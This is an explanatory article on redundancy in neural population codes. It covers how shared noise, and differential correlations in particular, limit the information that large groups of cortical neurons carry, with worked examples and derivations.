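# Redundancy in Neural Populations and the Limits That Shared Noise Puts on Information

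## How groups of neurons carry information, and what redundancy means

A population code represents a quantity, such as the angle of a line, the pitch of a sound or the direction of an upcoming arm movement, in the joint activity of many neurons. Single neurons respond unreliably, so pooling many of them gives a better estimate than any one alone. In the cerebral cortex, though, many neurons respond to similar things and share some of their random variation, so a second neuron may repeat much of what the first supplied. Neuroscientists call this overlap redundancy, and since the 1990s they have argued about how far it limits what a large population can encode. The answer also matters for estimating a brain's computing power by counting its neurons, because a count does not account for neurons that duplicate one another.

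### Spikes, tuning curves and noise

Neurons communicate mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that all have much the same size and shape, so the information must lie in how many spikes a neuron fires and when. Most research on redundancy uses only the number of spikes. For example, *Information processing with population codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2000) defines a neuron's response as its spikes per second over a few hundred milliseconds of stimulation.

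An experimenter can measure how a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to receive visual input) responds to tilted lines by showing lines at many angles, repeating each angle many times and averaging the spike counts. A neuron that prefers lines tilted 20 degrees to the right might average 22 spikes at that angle, 20 at 10 degrees, 16 for a vertical line and 2 for a horizontal one. The plot of these averages against angle is called the neuron's tuning curve, and it is shaped like a hill. The neuron fires most at the top of the hill, but a small rotation of the line hardly changes its spike count there. The same rotation changes the count much more on the slope, between 0 and 10 degrees, so the count best distinguishes nearby angles there.

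Not every neuron has such a curve. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) showed moving stripes to mice and recorded about 330 V1 neurons at a time. On average, 48% of the neurons were sensitive to the orientation of the stripes but not to the direction they drifted, 18% were tuned to the direction, and 34% were not appreciably tuned to either.

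Individual responses vary considerably around these averages. The same vertical line, shown four times, might draw 13, 21, 16 and 14 spikes from the example neuron. Researchers call this trial-to-trial variability noise. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, point out that this definition is procedural, because a response counts as noisy if it varies between identical presentations of a stimulus. Some of the variation comes from chance events in synapses and ion channels, but some may come from orderly activity unrelated to the line, such as the processing of another stimulus or of an internal state.

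### Signal correlation and noise correlation

If a second neuron also prefers right-tilted lines, the average responses of both neurons go up as the line turns from vertical to 10 degrees. This similarity in how their average responses change across stimuli is called signal correlation, and here it is positive. A neuron that preferred left-tilted lines would have a negative signal correlation with the first. Because signal correlation depends only on average responses, an experimenter can measure it even by recording the two neurons on different days.

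Measuring noise correlation requires recording both neurons at once while the same vertical line is shown, say, a hundred times. If the second neuron tends to exceed its average response on the same trials as the first, their noise correlation is positive. Signal and noise correlations can have different signs, because neurons with opposite preferences may still fluctuate together, for instance when the excitability of the whole area drifts from moment to moment.

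Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, explain the consequences of noise correlation with a graph. The first neuron's spike count is on the horizontal axis, the second's is on the vertical axis, and each trial is one point. A hundred showings of the vertical line give one cloud of points, and a hundred showings of the 10-degree line give another. An observer who sees a single new point has to guess which cloud it came from, and may guess wrong where the clouds overlap. Without noise correlation, and with equal scatter in both neurons, the clouds are round. Positive noise correlation stretches them into ellipses that run from lower left to upper right.

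Whether the stretching is harmful depends on where the clouds lie, even when the noise correlation is the same. If both neurons prefer right-tilted lines, the centres are at (16, 16) and (20, 20). The line joining them runs along the direction of the stretch, so the clouds overlap more than round clouds would. If the second neuron prefers left-tilted lines, the centres are at (16, 20) and (20, 16). The line joining them is then perpendicular to the stretch, so the clouds overlap less than round clouds would.

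### Measuring how well a population separates stimuli

The usual measure of separation is d′ (discriminability), the difference between the average responses to two stimuli divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the example neuron's counts have a standard deviation of 4 spikes, its d′ for the vertical and the 10-degree line is (20 − 16)/4 = 1.

With more neurons, the calculation requires a decoder, which is a rule fitted to data that estimates the stimulus from neural activity. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's count by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the list of differences between the neurons' average responses to the two stimuli, and Σ is the noise covariance matrix, a square grid with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. With those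 weights, d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The table applies this formula to pairs of neurons whose counts each have a standard deviation of 4.

| Change in average count, neuron 1 and neuron 2 | d′² with no noise correlation | d′² with noise correlation 0.1 | d′² with noise correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and +4 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
| +4 and −4 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 4.00 |
| +4 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| +4 and +0.8 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.12 |

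The first two rows are the clouds just described. If the noise is bell-shaped, a noise correlation of 0.5 lowers the share of correct guesses from 76% to 72% in the first row and raises it to 84% in the second. In the third row, the second neuron does not respond to the angle, but including it still improves the guesses. It shares some of the first neuron's noise, which the best decoder removes by subtracting half of the second neuron's count. For this reason, Kafashan and colleagues kept untuned neurons, which made up a third of their sample, in the analysis.

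The relative sign of the signal and noise correlations is therefore an imperfect guide to whether shared noise reduces information. Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2014), in *The Sign Rule and Beyond*, proved that if the two correlations have opposite signs for every pair in a population, the population carries more information than it would with independent noise. When the signs agree, they could prove a loss only for very weak correlations. The last row of the table shows why. Both correlations are positive there, and as the noise correlation grows, d′² first falls and then rises above its starting value. A September 2026 review, *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, still gives the relative sign of the two correlations as the main factor among several.

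For a stimulus that varies continuously, such as orientation, linear Fisher information replaces d′². It measures how precisely a linear decoder can tell nearby stimulus values apart. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, write it as I = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′, where f is the set of the population's tuning curves and f′ is their slopes. It equals one divided by the variance of the best unbiased linear estimate. For two stimuli a small distance apart, d′² is I times the square of that distance. The example neuron's mean response changes by 0.4 spikes per degree with a variance of 16, so its I is 0.16/16 = 0.01 per square degree, and an estimate from this neuron alone would have a standard deviation of 10 degrees.

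Linear Fisher information can be low even when the information is present, because it measures only what a weighted sum of the neurons' responses can extract. V1 neurons have plenty of linear information about orientation, because their average responses depend on it directly. As Kanitscheider and colleagues note, they also carry information about faces, but only elaborate nonlinear processing can extract it, so linear Fisher information about faces in V1 is low.

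If each neuron's noise is independent, all off-diagonal entries of Σ are zero and the formula reduces to a sum in which each neuron contributes the square of its slope divided by its variance. A hundred neurons like the example would give I = 1 per square degree and an error of 1 degree. Information grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and the error shrinks with the square root of that number. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke give the matching case for two stimuli, with identical neurons that each contribute 1 to d′². A hundred of these neurons reach a d′² of 100 if their noise is independent, but only about 9 if every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1, because information in such a correlated population has a ceiling.

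Experimenters use trial shuffling to measure the effect of noise correlations in real recordings. They take all the trials with one stimulus and permute their order separately for each neuron, so that a row of the new data might combine neuron 1 from trial 12 with neuron 2 from trial 57. This removes the correlations but preserves each neuron's average response and variability. When Kafashan and colleagues shuffled their data, information rose linearly with the number of neurons, as it would if each neuron's information simply added. In the unshuffled data, it fell below that line. The percentage of correct guesses would not have shown this difference, because it levels off near 100 in both cases.

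The effect of noise correlations can also be hard to detect in pairs of neurons. In a model that Averbeck and colleagues examined, with noise correlations of at most 0.1, shuffling changed the information in a pair by less than 1%, but in a population of a few thousand neurons the shuffled information was almost 25 times the true figure. They therefore warn against treating shuffled data, or neurons recorded one at a time, as a substitute for a real population.

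Fitting a decoder also introduces errors, because the number of trials is limited. Kanitscheider and colleagues simulated 50 neurons whose true information they knew. Putting the measured averages and covariances directly into the formula greatly overestimated that information. Fitting a decoder on some trials and testing it on others underestimated it, and took about 25 times as many trials as neurons to reach 90% of the true value. They derived a correction for the direct method. With 250 trials per stimulus, the corrected estimate came within 11% of the true value, compared with 24% for the fitted decoder. An underestimate that worsens as the experimenter adds neurons could be mistaken for a sign that the added neurons carry little new information.

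### Redundancy and synergy in bits

Fisher information and d′ apply to small changes in a stimulus or to pairs of stimuli. For larger sets, researchers use Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much, on average, seeing the response reduces an observer's uncertainty about the stimulus. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely alternatives. Latham and Roudi (2011), in *Role of correlations in population coding*, use the example of bars at 12 equally likely angles. Identifying the angle of a bar takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

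Redundancy is the amount by which the information in separate neurons, added up, exceeds the information in the group. For two neurons with responses r₁ and r₂ and a stimulus S,

redundancy = I(S; r₁) + I(S; r₂) − I(S; r₁, r₂).

A negative result means that the pair carries more information together than its members do separately, which is called synergy. Schneidman (2014), in *Noise, Correlations, and Information in Neural Population Codes*, uses the same quantity with the sign reversed.

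Suppose a line is equally likely to be vertical or horizontal, and each of two neurons spikes on 90% of vertical trials and 10% of horizontal ones. Each neuron alone supplies 0.53 bits of information about the line's orientation. If their errors are independent, the two together supply 0.74 bits, and the redundancy is 0.32 bits. If the second neuron is an exact copy of the first, errors included, the pair supplies 0.53 bits, the same as one neuron, and the redundancy is 0.53 bits.

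As an example of synergy, suppose two neurons each spike on half of all trials, whichever line appears. When the line is vertical, either both spike or neither does, and when it is horizontal, exactly one spikes. One neuron's response gives no information about the line, but the two responses together identify it every time, so the pair has one bit of synergy. All of this information comes from the noise correlation, which changes with the stimulus.

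The pair with independent errors has a redundancy of 0.32 bits, even though it has no noise correlation and its d′² is the sum of the two neurons' values. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2001), in *Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway*, give the algebra for groups of any size. For a pair, redundancy equals the information that one response gives about the other when the stimulus is unknown, minus the information it still gives once the stimulus is known. With independent errors, the second term is zero, and the first is 0.32 bits because both neurons follow the same line. For the exact copies, the terms are 1 bit and 0.47 bits. Any claim that neurons are redundant therefore has to name the measure used, because similar tuning is enough to make neurons redundant in bits, while Fisher information shows redundancy only where noise is shared.

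The measure in bits is a difference, so redundant and synergistic information in the same pair of neurons can cancel and give a score of zero, as *A Synergistic Perspective on Information Flow and Encoding* explains. Some recent work, such as *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* (2026), therefore splits the pair's information into four parts: information unique to the first neuron, information unique to the second, information that both carry, and information available only from the two together.

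### What "the effective number of neurons" can mean

Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke say that positive noise correlation reduces the "effective size" of a population. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*, refer to the "effective dimensionality" of a code. These are different quantities, and at least four quantities could be called an effective number of neurons.

One relevant quantity is the number of neurons needed to carry most of the information, say 95%, about a single variable such as orientation. This number may be small because most of the other neurons carry no information about the variable. Panzeri and colleagues cite work in which a small, well-chosen subset held essentially all the information in the recorded group, while random subsets held steadily more as they grew. The number may also be small because nearly all the neurons carry the same information,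 which is how Kafashan and colleagues interpret mouse V1. Experiments that decode a variable from increasing numbers of neurons provide evidence about this number, but only for that variable.

Population activity can also be described by the number of dimensions it occupies. The state of a thousand neurons is a point in a space with a thousand axes, one for each neuron, but if their activity rises and falls together, all the points lie near one line. Researchers estimate dimensionality from how activity covaries across many stimuli or moments, so the estimate depends on how varied those stimuli or moments were.

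Another measure of a population is its computing capacity, the number of different functions that a downstream reader could extract from it. Suppose a reader must respond only to lines that are vertical and red or horizontal and green. If each neuron is tuned only to orientation or only to colour, the reader cannot do this by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of their activity. It can if the population also includes one neuron that fires only for vertical red lines. Panzeri and colleagues call such tuning nonlinear mixed selectivity. The added neuron makes a new function available, even though it may supply no new information about either orientation or colour.

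Last, redundancy can mean the number of neurons that a brain can lose without harm. Schneidman observes that 100 neurons which either spike or stay silent have about 10³⁰ possible patterns, but if every pattern meant something different, one missing spike could change the message. Overlap between neurons reduces that variety but makes it possible to correct errors. Whether a given loss does harm also depends on how the activity is decoded. A decoder that relies on subtracting one neuron's noise from another's will do worse when the first neuron dies, even if the surviving neurons hold enough information for a decoder with new weights. The only way to find out whether a loss does harm is to silence or destroy neurons and observe behaviour.

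The four numbers can differ widely. In a population of 1,000 neurons with the same tuning to orientation and independent noise, it takes 950 neurons to carry 95% of the information about orientation, yet the average responses vary along a single dimension, so a reader can compute little from them. If half the neurons died, the error of the best estimate would grow by about 41%. In a second population, the neurons might share much of their noise about orientation, and each might also respond to its own mixture of colour, position and movement. A few dozen of these neurons might carry nearly all the population's information about orientation, while the average responses spread over hundreds of dimensions and the other neurons support functions that those few dozen cannot. An experimenter who decoded only orientation would find most of the second population unnecessary.

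## Theory: which shared noise puts a ceiling on information

### Averaging neurons that share noise

The simplest decoder averages the spike counts of all the neurons. Suppose that N neurons have the same variance σ² and that every pair has the same noise correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

Without noise correlation this is σ²/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. With a positive correlation it levels off at ρσ², because all the neurons share part of the noise and averaging leaves the shared part intact. The number of independent neurons whose average would be equally reliable is

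effective number = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

which never exceeds 1/ρ. At a noise correlation of 0.1, 10 neurons are worth 5.3 independent ones, 100 are worth 9.2 and 1,000 are worth 9.9.

*The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code* (Abbott and Dayan, 1999) describes how neuroscientists first interpreted this result. Recordings from MT, a motion-sensitive area of the monkey's visual cortex, had shown noise correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2, and in 1994 Shadlen and Newsome suggested that accuracy would stop improving beyond about 100 neurons. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) note that with correlations of 0.15 to 0.20, averaging across neurons is at most two to three times as accurate as using a single neuron, however many are averaged. A cortical area has far more than 100 neurons, so on this account nearly all of them would add nothing to the estimate of a given variable.

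### Why varied tuning can remove the ceiling

The account depends on averaging the neurons' counts, which is often a poor way to decode. Suppose a population has 1,000 copies of the V1 neuron from the previous section, whose count rises by 0.4 spikes per degree with a variance of 16, and every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1. If all the counts rise as the line turns to the right, the best decoder is the average, and its error is 3.2 degrees. If half the neurons instead prefer left-tilted lines, their counts fall by 0.4 spikes per degree. A decoder can then subtract their average from the average of the others, which cancels the shared noise but keeps the effect of a rotation. The error drops to 0.30 degrees, slightly better than the 0.32 degrees that 1,000 independent neurons would give.

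Abbott and Dayan worked out the general case. When every pair has the same noise correlation and N is large, the linear Fisher information approaches

N × (variance of the slopes across neurons) / [σ²(1 − ρ)].

The information grows in proportion to N as long as the neurons' slopes differ, even if they all have the same sign. If the slopes average 0.4 spikes per degree with a standard deviation of 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.79 per square degree for 1,000 neurons and 7.0 for 10,000. If the slopes are identical, the information never exceeds 0.1. Abbott and Dayan found the same growth when the noise increases with the firing rate. They concluded that correlation of this kind limits accuracy only if all the neurons share the same tuning, which is rare. Their result assumes a decoder that exploits the differences between neurons, and they did not ask how a brain circuit could implement one.

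Cortical neurons with similar preferences tend to share more noise, a pattern called limited-range correlation. Models of this pattern gave conflicting results on whether information levels off as neurons are added. Abbott and Dayan ordered neurons by preferred stimulus and made the correlation between two neurons fall with the number of neurons between them. Information still grew in proportion to N. But in that model, a neuron shares as much noise with its tenth neighbour in a population of 100 as in one of 100,000, even though the tenth neighbour in the larger population has almost the same preference. If the correlation instead depends on the difference between preferred angles, neighbours share more noise as the population grows. Abbott and Dayan mention this as the one condition under which information in their models levels off.

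In 2001, Sompolinsky and colleagues studied homogeneous populations, in which every tuning curve is a shifted copy of the same curve. *Self-organization of nonlinearly coupled neural fluctuations into synergistic population codes* (2022) summarises this line of theory as showing that information in such a population grows linearly with the number of neurons if noise correlations are zero, grows faster than linearly if they are negative, and reaches a ceiling if they are positive.

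The geometry of the noise explains why these models disagree. With one axis per neuron, the cloud of responses to a fixed stimulus has N perpendicular directions, some noisy and some quiet. Linear Fisher information is the sum, over these directions, of the squared length of f′ along each direction divided by the noise variance there. The total squared length of f′ grows in proportion to N, because every neuron adds the square of its slope. If a large share of the population fluctuates together along a direction, the variance there also grows in proportion to N, so that direction's contribution stays constant. The variance stays small along quiet directions, so if even 1% of the squared length of f′ lies in them, the information grows without limit as N increases.

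In a homogeneous population, f′ and the shared noise both change smoothly from one neuron to the next in order of preference, and almost all of f′ lies in directions with a lot of noise. Irregular tuning curves make f′ jagged, and the jagged part lies in directions with little noise. Shamir and Sompolinsky showed in 2006 that such diversity restores the growth of information with N. *The effect of noise correlations in populations of diversely tuned neurons* (Ecker, Berens and colleagues, 2011) reported that stronger limited-range correlations could even improve accuracy. If each neuron's own variability stays fixed, stronger correlation stretches the cloud of responses in some directions and narrows it in others, which reduces its overall spread, or noise entropy. When noise entropy was held constant, the accuracy of a very large population did not depend on the noise correlations. Hu and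 colleagues analysed the extreme case, in which well-chosen correlations make the cloud completely flat in a direction that f′ partly follows. The population then encodes the stimulus as well as if its neurons had no noise.

### The shared noise that no decoder can remove

Diversity does not help against noise that looks exactly like a change in the stimulus. Suppose that on each trial the signal reaching a population is off by a small random angle with variance ε. On a trial where the error is half a degree, every neuron responds to a 10-degree line as though it were at 10.5 degrees. A neuron with a slope of 0.4 spikes per degree fires 0.2 spikes more than usual, and one with a slope of −0.1 fires 0.05 fewer. Even with perfect information about the tuning curves, a decoder cannot correct the error, because a line at 10.5 degrees would shift the responses in the same way.

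Across trials, this error gives each pair of neurons a covariance equal to ε times the product of their slopes. The covariances of all the pairs form the matrix εf′f′ᵀ. Moreno-Bote and colleagues identified this pattern in 2014 and called it differential correlations, because f′ is the derivative of the tuning curves. Others call them information-limiting correlations. The ceiling follows in a few lines of algebra, which Kafashan and colleagues also set out. First split the noise covariance into the stimulus-like part and everything else, Σ₀:

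Σ = Σ₀ + εf′f′ᵀ.

Linear Fisher information needs the inverse of Σ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for a matrix plus a product of this kind, gives

Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ − εΣ₀⁻¹f′f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹/(1 + εf′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹f′).

Let I₀ = f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹f′, the information that the population would have without the stimulus-like noise. Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by f′ᵀ on the left and f′ on the right gives

I = I₀ − εI₀²/(1 + εI₀) = I₀/(1 + εI₀).

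Taking reciprocals makes the result easier to interpret:

1/I = 1/I₀ + ε.

The left side, the variance of the best estimate, is the sum of 1/I₀, which more neurons can reduce, and ε, which they cannot. As I₀ grows without limit, the information approaches the ceiling I∞ = 1/ε.

Plain averaging is the special case in which all the slopes are equal. f′ then points in the direction in which all the neurons rise and fall together, so uniform noise correlation is itself a differential correlation. For the 1,000 neurons with identical slopes, ε is 10 square degrees, which gives the error of about 3.2 degrees. If the slopes differ, uniform noise no longer points along f′, and the ceiling disappears.

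Moreno-Bote and colleagues also proposed that differential correlations are the only noise correlations that can produce a ceiling. Their proof covered only certain kinds of covariance matrix, according to *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026), which gives a general proof for groups drawn from a fixed population. Suppose that information rises towards a ceiling I∞ as neurons join the group. A group of N neurons has information I_N below the ceiling, so subtracting f′f′ᵀ/I∞ from its noise covariance gives no direction a negative variance. The result is a valid covariance matrix Σ₀. Its information I₀ satisfies 1/I₀ = 1/I_N − 1/I∞ and so grows without limit as I_N approaches the ceiling.

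For neurons sampled from an existing brain area, then, information has a ceiling if and only if the noise contains differential correlations. The theory describes the form that limiting noise must take, but experiments have to determine whether an area contains any. Moosavi and colleagues add an exception for populations that grow, for instance through the birth of new neurons, where information can approach a limit from above without differential correlations.

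### How many neurons reach the ceiling

Predicting how quickly information approaches the ceiling requires an assumption about I₀. The usual one is that each neuron would add the same average amount, c, if there were no ceiling, so that I₀ = cN. Then

1/I_N = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞.

The half-saturation size is N* = I∞/c, and a population of N neurons carries the fraction N/(N + N*) of the ceiling. Reaching 95% of the ceiling therefore takes N95 = 19N* neurons, while 90% takes 9N* and 99% takes 99N*.

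The example neuron contributes c = 0.01 per square degree. If its population has independent noise plus a stimulus-like error with a standard deviation of half a degree, then ε is 0.25 square degrees, I∞ is 4 per square degree, N* is 400 and N95 is 7,600.

| Neurons | Share of the ceiling | Error with the ceiling (degrees) | Error if all noise were independent (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 1.12 | 1.00 |
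| 400 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 7,600 | 95% | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 99.6% | 0.50 | 0.03 |

With 100 neurons, the two errors differ by only 12%, so an experimenter recording that many could easily miss the ceiling. With 100,000 neurons, the errors differ by a factor of 16. Nearly all the improvement comes from the first few thousand neurons, but any 7,600 from this population would provide it, and every neuron is informative on its own.

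N* depends on the ratio of I∞ to c, so it can stay the same when the information changes. If a clearer stimulus doubles both c and I∞, the population carries twice as much information but still needs 7,600 neurons to reach 95% of I∞. Calcium imaging, however, infers spikes from fluorescence and adds some error to every neuron's signal. Error that is independent between neurons lowers c but leaves I∞ unchanged, so the estimate of N* is too large. Kafashan and colleagues therefore treat population sizes estimated from imaging as upper bounds.

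### Why decisive noise can be invisible in pairs

In the example, the stimulus-like error gives two neurons a covariance of 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04. Each neuron has a variance of 16, so the resulting noise correlation is 0.04/16 = 0.0025. This equals 1/N*, as it does in general for similar neurons whose remaining noise is independent. A population with an N95 in the tens of thousands, the range that Kafashan and colleagues estimate for mouse V1, might have an N* of 2,500, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.0004. Two neurons with opposite slopes have a negative correlation of the same size, so the average over all pairs can be zero.

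Correlations this small are hard to measure. The standard error of a measured correlation is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of trials. Separating 0.0025 from zero by two standard errors would take about 640,000 presentations of the same stimulus, or more than seven days at one per second. An experimenter could pool many pairs of neurons, but would then have to separate the limiting noise from other shared noise with correlations of perhaps 0.1, which is 40 times as strong and may not reduce the information.

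The small correlation has a large effect in large populations because it adds up across neurons. When a decoder sums N neurons with weights that match their slopes, the variance of their independent noise grows in proportion to N, while the variance of the stimulus-like noise grows with N². In the example, the stimulus-like noise reduces the information in a pair of neurons by 0.5% and the information in 100,000 neurons by a factor of 250. In *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of 100 neurons with an ε of about 0.001. The average noise correlation was near zero, and each neuron's variance was within about 1% of its mean, as for ordinary random spiking. Removing the correlations still increased the information.

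Experimenters therefore look for a ceiling by examining how information grows with the number of neurons. If the theory and the assumption about I₀ are both correct, a plot of 1/I_N against 1/N is a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/I∞. A line that meets the axis at zero indicates no ceiling.

### Noise inherited from the input

Stimulus-like noise arises whenever a large population receives its information from a smaller or noisier one. No processing can add information about the stimulus that its input lacks. If 100 independent input neurons like the example together carry information of 1 per square degree, a cortical area that receives only their output cannot estimate the line's orientation to better than 1 degree, even with a million neurons. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* gives this as the reason to expect differential correlations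 in the cortex, where neurons inherit both signal and noise from a smaller population. An input error that looks like a rotation of the line passes through the same connections as a real rotation, so it changes each cortical neuron's count in proportion to that neuron's slope.

Zylberberg and colleagues analysed two layers of neurons joined by feedforward connections. Let the first layer hold information I_x, and let I_η be the information that the second layer would have if only its own noise mattered. When the second layer simply adds up its inputs, the most information that can arrive satisfies

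1/I_y = 1/I_x + 1/I_η.

This is the ceiling equation with 1/I_x in place of ε. Adding neurons to the second layer can increase I_η, but I_y never exceeds I_x. If the 100 input neurons feed 10,000 cortical neurons with an I_η of 100 per square degree, I_y is 0.99 per square degree.

Kanitscheider and colleagues applied the idea to vision in a second 2015 paper, on the origin of information-limiting correlations. They modelled V1 neurons that extract orientation from a noisy image. The model produced a ceiling on information and realistic noise correlations even when the network computed optimally. *Learning shapes cortical dynamics to enhance integration of relevant sensory input* finds that, in network models, information-limiting correlations are largest when the network integrates its input optimally, so their presence does not imply that a circuit works badly.

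Differential correlations can come from a circuit's own dynamics as well as from inherited noise. *Self-organization of nonlinearly coupled neural fluctuations into synergistic population codes* finds that the dynamics generate them in a simulated circuit whose neurons excite and inhibit one another. In one of the circuit's states, the correlations greatly slowed the growth of information, though information still grew roughly linearly over the sizes simulated.

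Noise along f′ also has an advantage when a population passes its information on. Zylberberg and colleagues compared two populations of 100 neurons with the same tuning curves and information. One had extra noise along f′, and the other had extra noise in a slightly different direction. They then added independent noise to every neuron, as a later stage of processing would. The population with noise along f′ kept much more of its information.

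One population's cloud was already wide along f′, so a little more noise made little difference. The other population's cloud was long and thin and lay at a slight angle to f′. Its information depended on how thin the cloud was, and independent noise quickly thickens a thin cloud. In simulations where the second layer either spiked or stayed silent, a tilt of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) was enough to make transmission poor.

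Later noise weakens the case for escaping the ceiling through diversity, because a population that avoids the ceiling holds its information in directions with little noise, where noise added later can overwhelm it. Zylberberg and colleagues found that a code without redundancy transmits most of its information only if the next layer has many more neurons than the first. With differential correlations, both layers only need to be large.

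### Information lost through imperfect computation

A circuit can also lose information without adding any noise. Suppose 100 input neurons all have a slope of 0.4 spikes per degree, but half have a variance of 4 and half a variance of 36. A decoder that gives the reliable neurons more weight obtains information of 2.2 per square degree. A circuit that adds all the counts with equal weight obtains 0.8, a loss of 64%. Every neuron that receives this total has the same error, which looks like a rotation of the line, so adding neurons after this step cannot recover the loss.

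Beck and colleagues argued in 2012 that approximate computation of this kind, rather than noise, probably accounts for most of the variability in behaviour on complex tasks. Kafashan and colleagues suspect that it is also the main source of the ceiling in V1. They reason that solving most of the brain's problems exactly would take an intractable amount of computation, so the brain has to approximate, and approximations lose information. They offer this as an interpretation, since they measured how information grows and could not identify where it was lost.

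The source of a ceiling determines what could raise it. If noise in the sense organ sets the ceiling, only a better signal would help. If the circuit weights its inputs badly, better connections would raise I∞ with the same neurons. Adding more neurons of the same kind would not help in either case. But a low ceiling does not by itself imply that the brain could do the same work with fewer neurons, because some of them may be there to improve the computation that comes before the ceiling.

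### Coarse discriminations and nonlinear codes

The derivation concerns small changes in a single variable, and a ceiling on fine discrimination may hardly matter when the stimuli are far apart. In the example, two lines 1 degree apart have a d′ of at most 2, so an observer shown one of them can guess which it is correctly at most 84% of the time. For lines 10 degrees apart, the observer can guess correctly 99.9% of the time using only 40 neurons, although these carry just 9% of the information that the ceiling allows.

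Kafashan and colleagues extended the formulas to coarse discriminations by replacing f′ with the difference between the average responses to the two stimuli, divided by the angle between them. The noise that limits information is then the noise along that difference. Because tuning curves are nonlinear, the difference between the responses to 0 and 45 degrees does not point in the same direction as the change in response caused by a 1-degree rotation. Each discrimination therefore has its own ceiling, and an estimate of I∞ from one pair of stimuli may not hold for another.

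Linear Fisher information also leaves out whatever only a nonlinear decoder can extract. When Abbott and Dayan let the noise vary with the stimulus, the full Fisher information gained an extra term, because the variances and covariances of the responses then carry information. This term too grew in proportion to N. There are many more such statistics than neurons, since N neurons have on the order of N² products of two responses and N³ products of three. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* argues that the studies which found unlimited information in these products treated a large cortical population in isolation. Once the population receives its input from a smaller one, the products become highly redundant too. A nonlinear decoder may therefore exceed the ceiling on linear information, but the information in the input still limits it.

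### When strong noise correlations help

Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, dispute the common belief that shared noise is harmful in neurons with similar tuning. For a pair of neurons with weak signal correlation ρₛ and noise correlation ρₙ, they show that noise correlation changes the mutual information by an amount roughly proportional to

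ρₙ(ρₙ − βρₛ),

where β is at most 1 and falls as the neurons become more reliable. If β is 1 and the signal correlation is 0.2, a noise correlation of 0.1 reduces the information and one of 0.3 increases it. The last row of the table of d′² values in the previous section follows the same pattern.

They tested the prediction on ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the eye's output, in a rat's retina. The pattern of noise correlations was similar for three different films, but its effect on information differed. The correlations generally reduced information when the film was a flickering checkerboard, but increased it when the film showed moving discs, for which the signal correlations were positive and about as large as the noise correlations.

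In a numerical model of two neurons, even differential correlations raised the mutual information once they were strong, although they always lowered the Fisher information. The gain comes from the curvature of the tuning curves over the full range of stimuli, which Fisher information does not capture.

The ceiling still applies, because these results compare correlated neurons with uncorrelated ones, while the ceiling concerns what happens as more neurons join a correlated population. The results also depend partly on holding each neuron's variability fixed, which makes the cloud of responses more compact as the correlation rises. When Mahuas and colleagues held the noise entropy fixed instead, strong correlations still helped, but the threshold for a signal correlation of 0.2 rose to about 0.38.

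Their model of a large population does show how narrowly the ceiling applies. The neurons tile the visual scene, and the total information about the scene grows in proportion to their number because each added neuron covers a new part of it. Noise correlations between neighbours make the population encode the broad features of an image less precisely and the fine details more precisely. A population can therefore be near its ceiling for the angle of one line and still gain information about a whole image with every added neuron.

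### Power-law noise and growth without a ceiling

Moosavi and colleagues question whether the visual cortex has an information ceiling even for a single variable. They reanalysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice that viewed gratings tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. They measured how the noise and f′ are distributed over the perpendicular directions of the response cloud, rather than fitting the ceiling formula, and worked out what this distribution implies for larger populations.

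They found two regularities. When they ranked the directions by variance, the variance λ of the i-th direction fell roughly as i^−(1+α) over the leading part of the ranking, with α = 0.164 in one mouse. The share of f′ that lay along a direction was proportional to λ^γ, so f′ favoured the noisy directions. Putting the second regularity into the sum over directions makes the information proportional to

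N × Σλ^(γ−1)/Σλ^γ.

If γ is 1, the information grows in proportion to N. The numerator Σλ⁰ equals the number of neurons, and the denominator is the total variance, which also grows in proportion to N. If γ is 2, the information levels off. The numerator is then the total variance, and the denominator is a sum of squares, dominated by the largest directions, that grows as N². The threshold between growth and a ceiling is γ = (2 + α)/(1 + α).

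For that mouse, the measured γ was 1.42, below the critical value of 1.86. With these exponents, information grows as N^0.52, more slowly than in independent neurons but without limit. The other four mice gave the same result, and so did a second analysis that corrected for the limited number of trials. The shared noise makes the neurons redundant, but on this account f′ has large enough components in the low-noise directions to prevent a ceiling.

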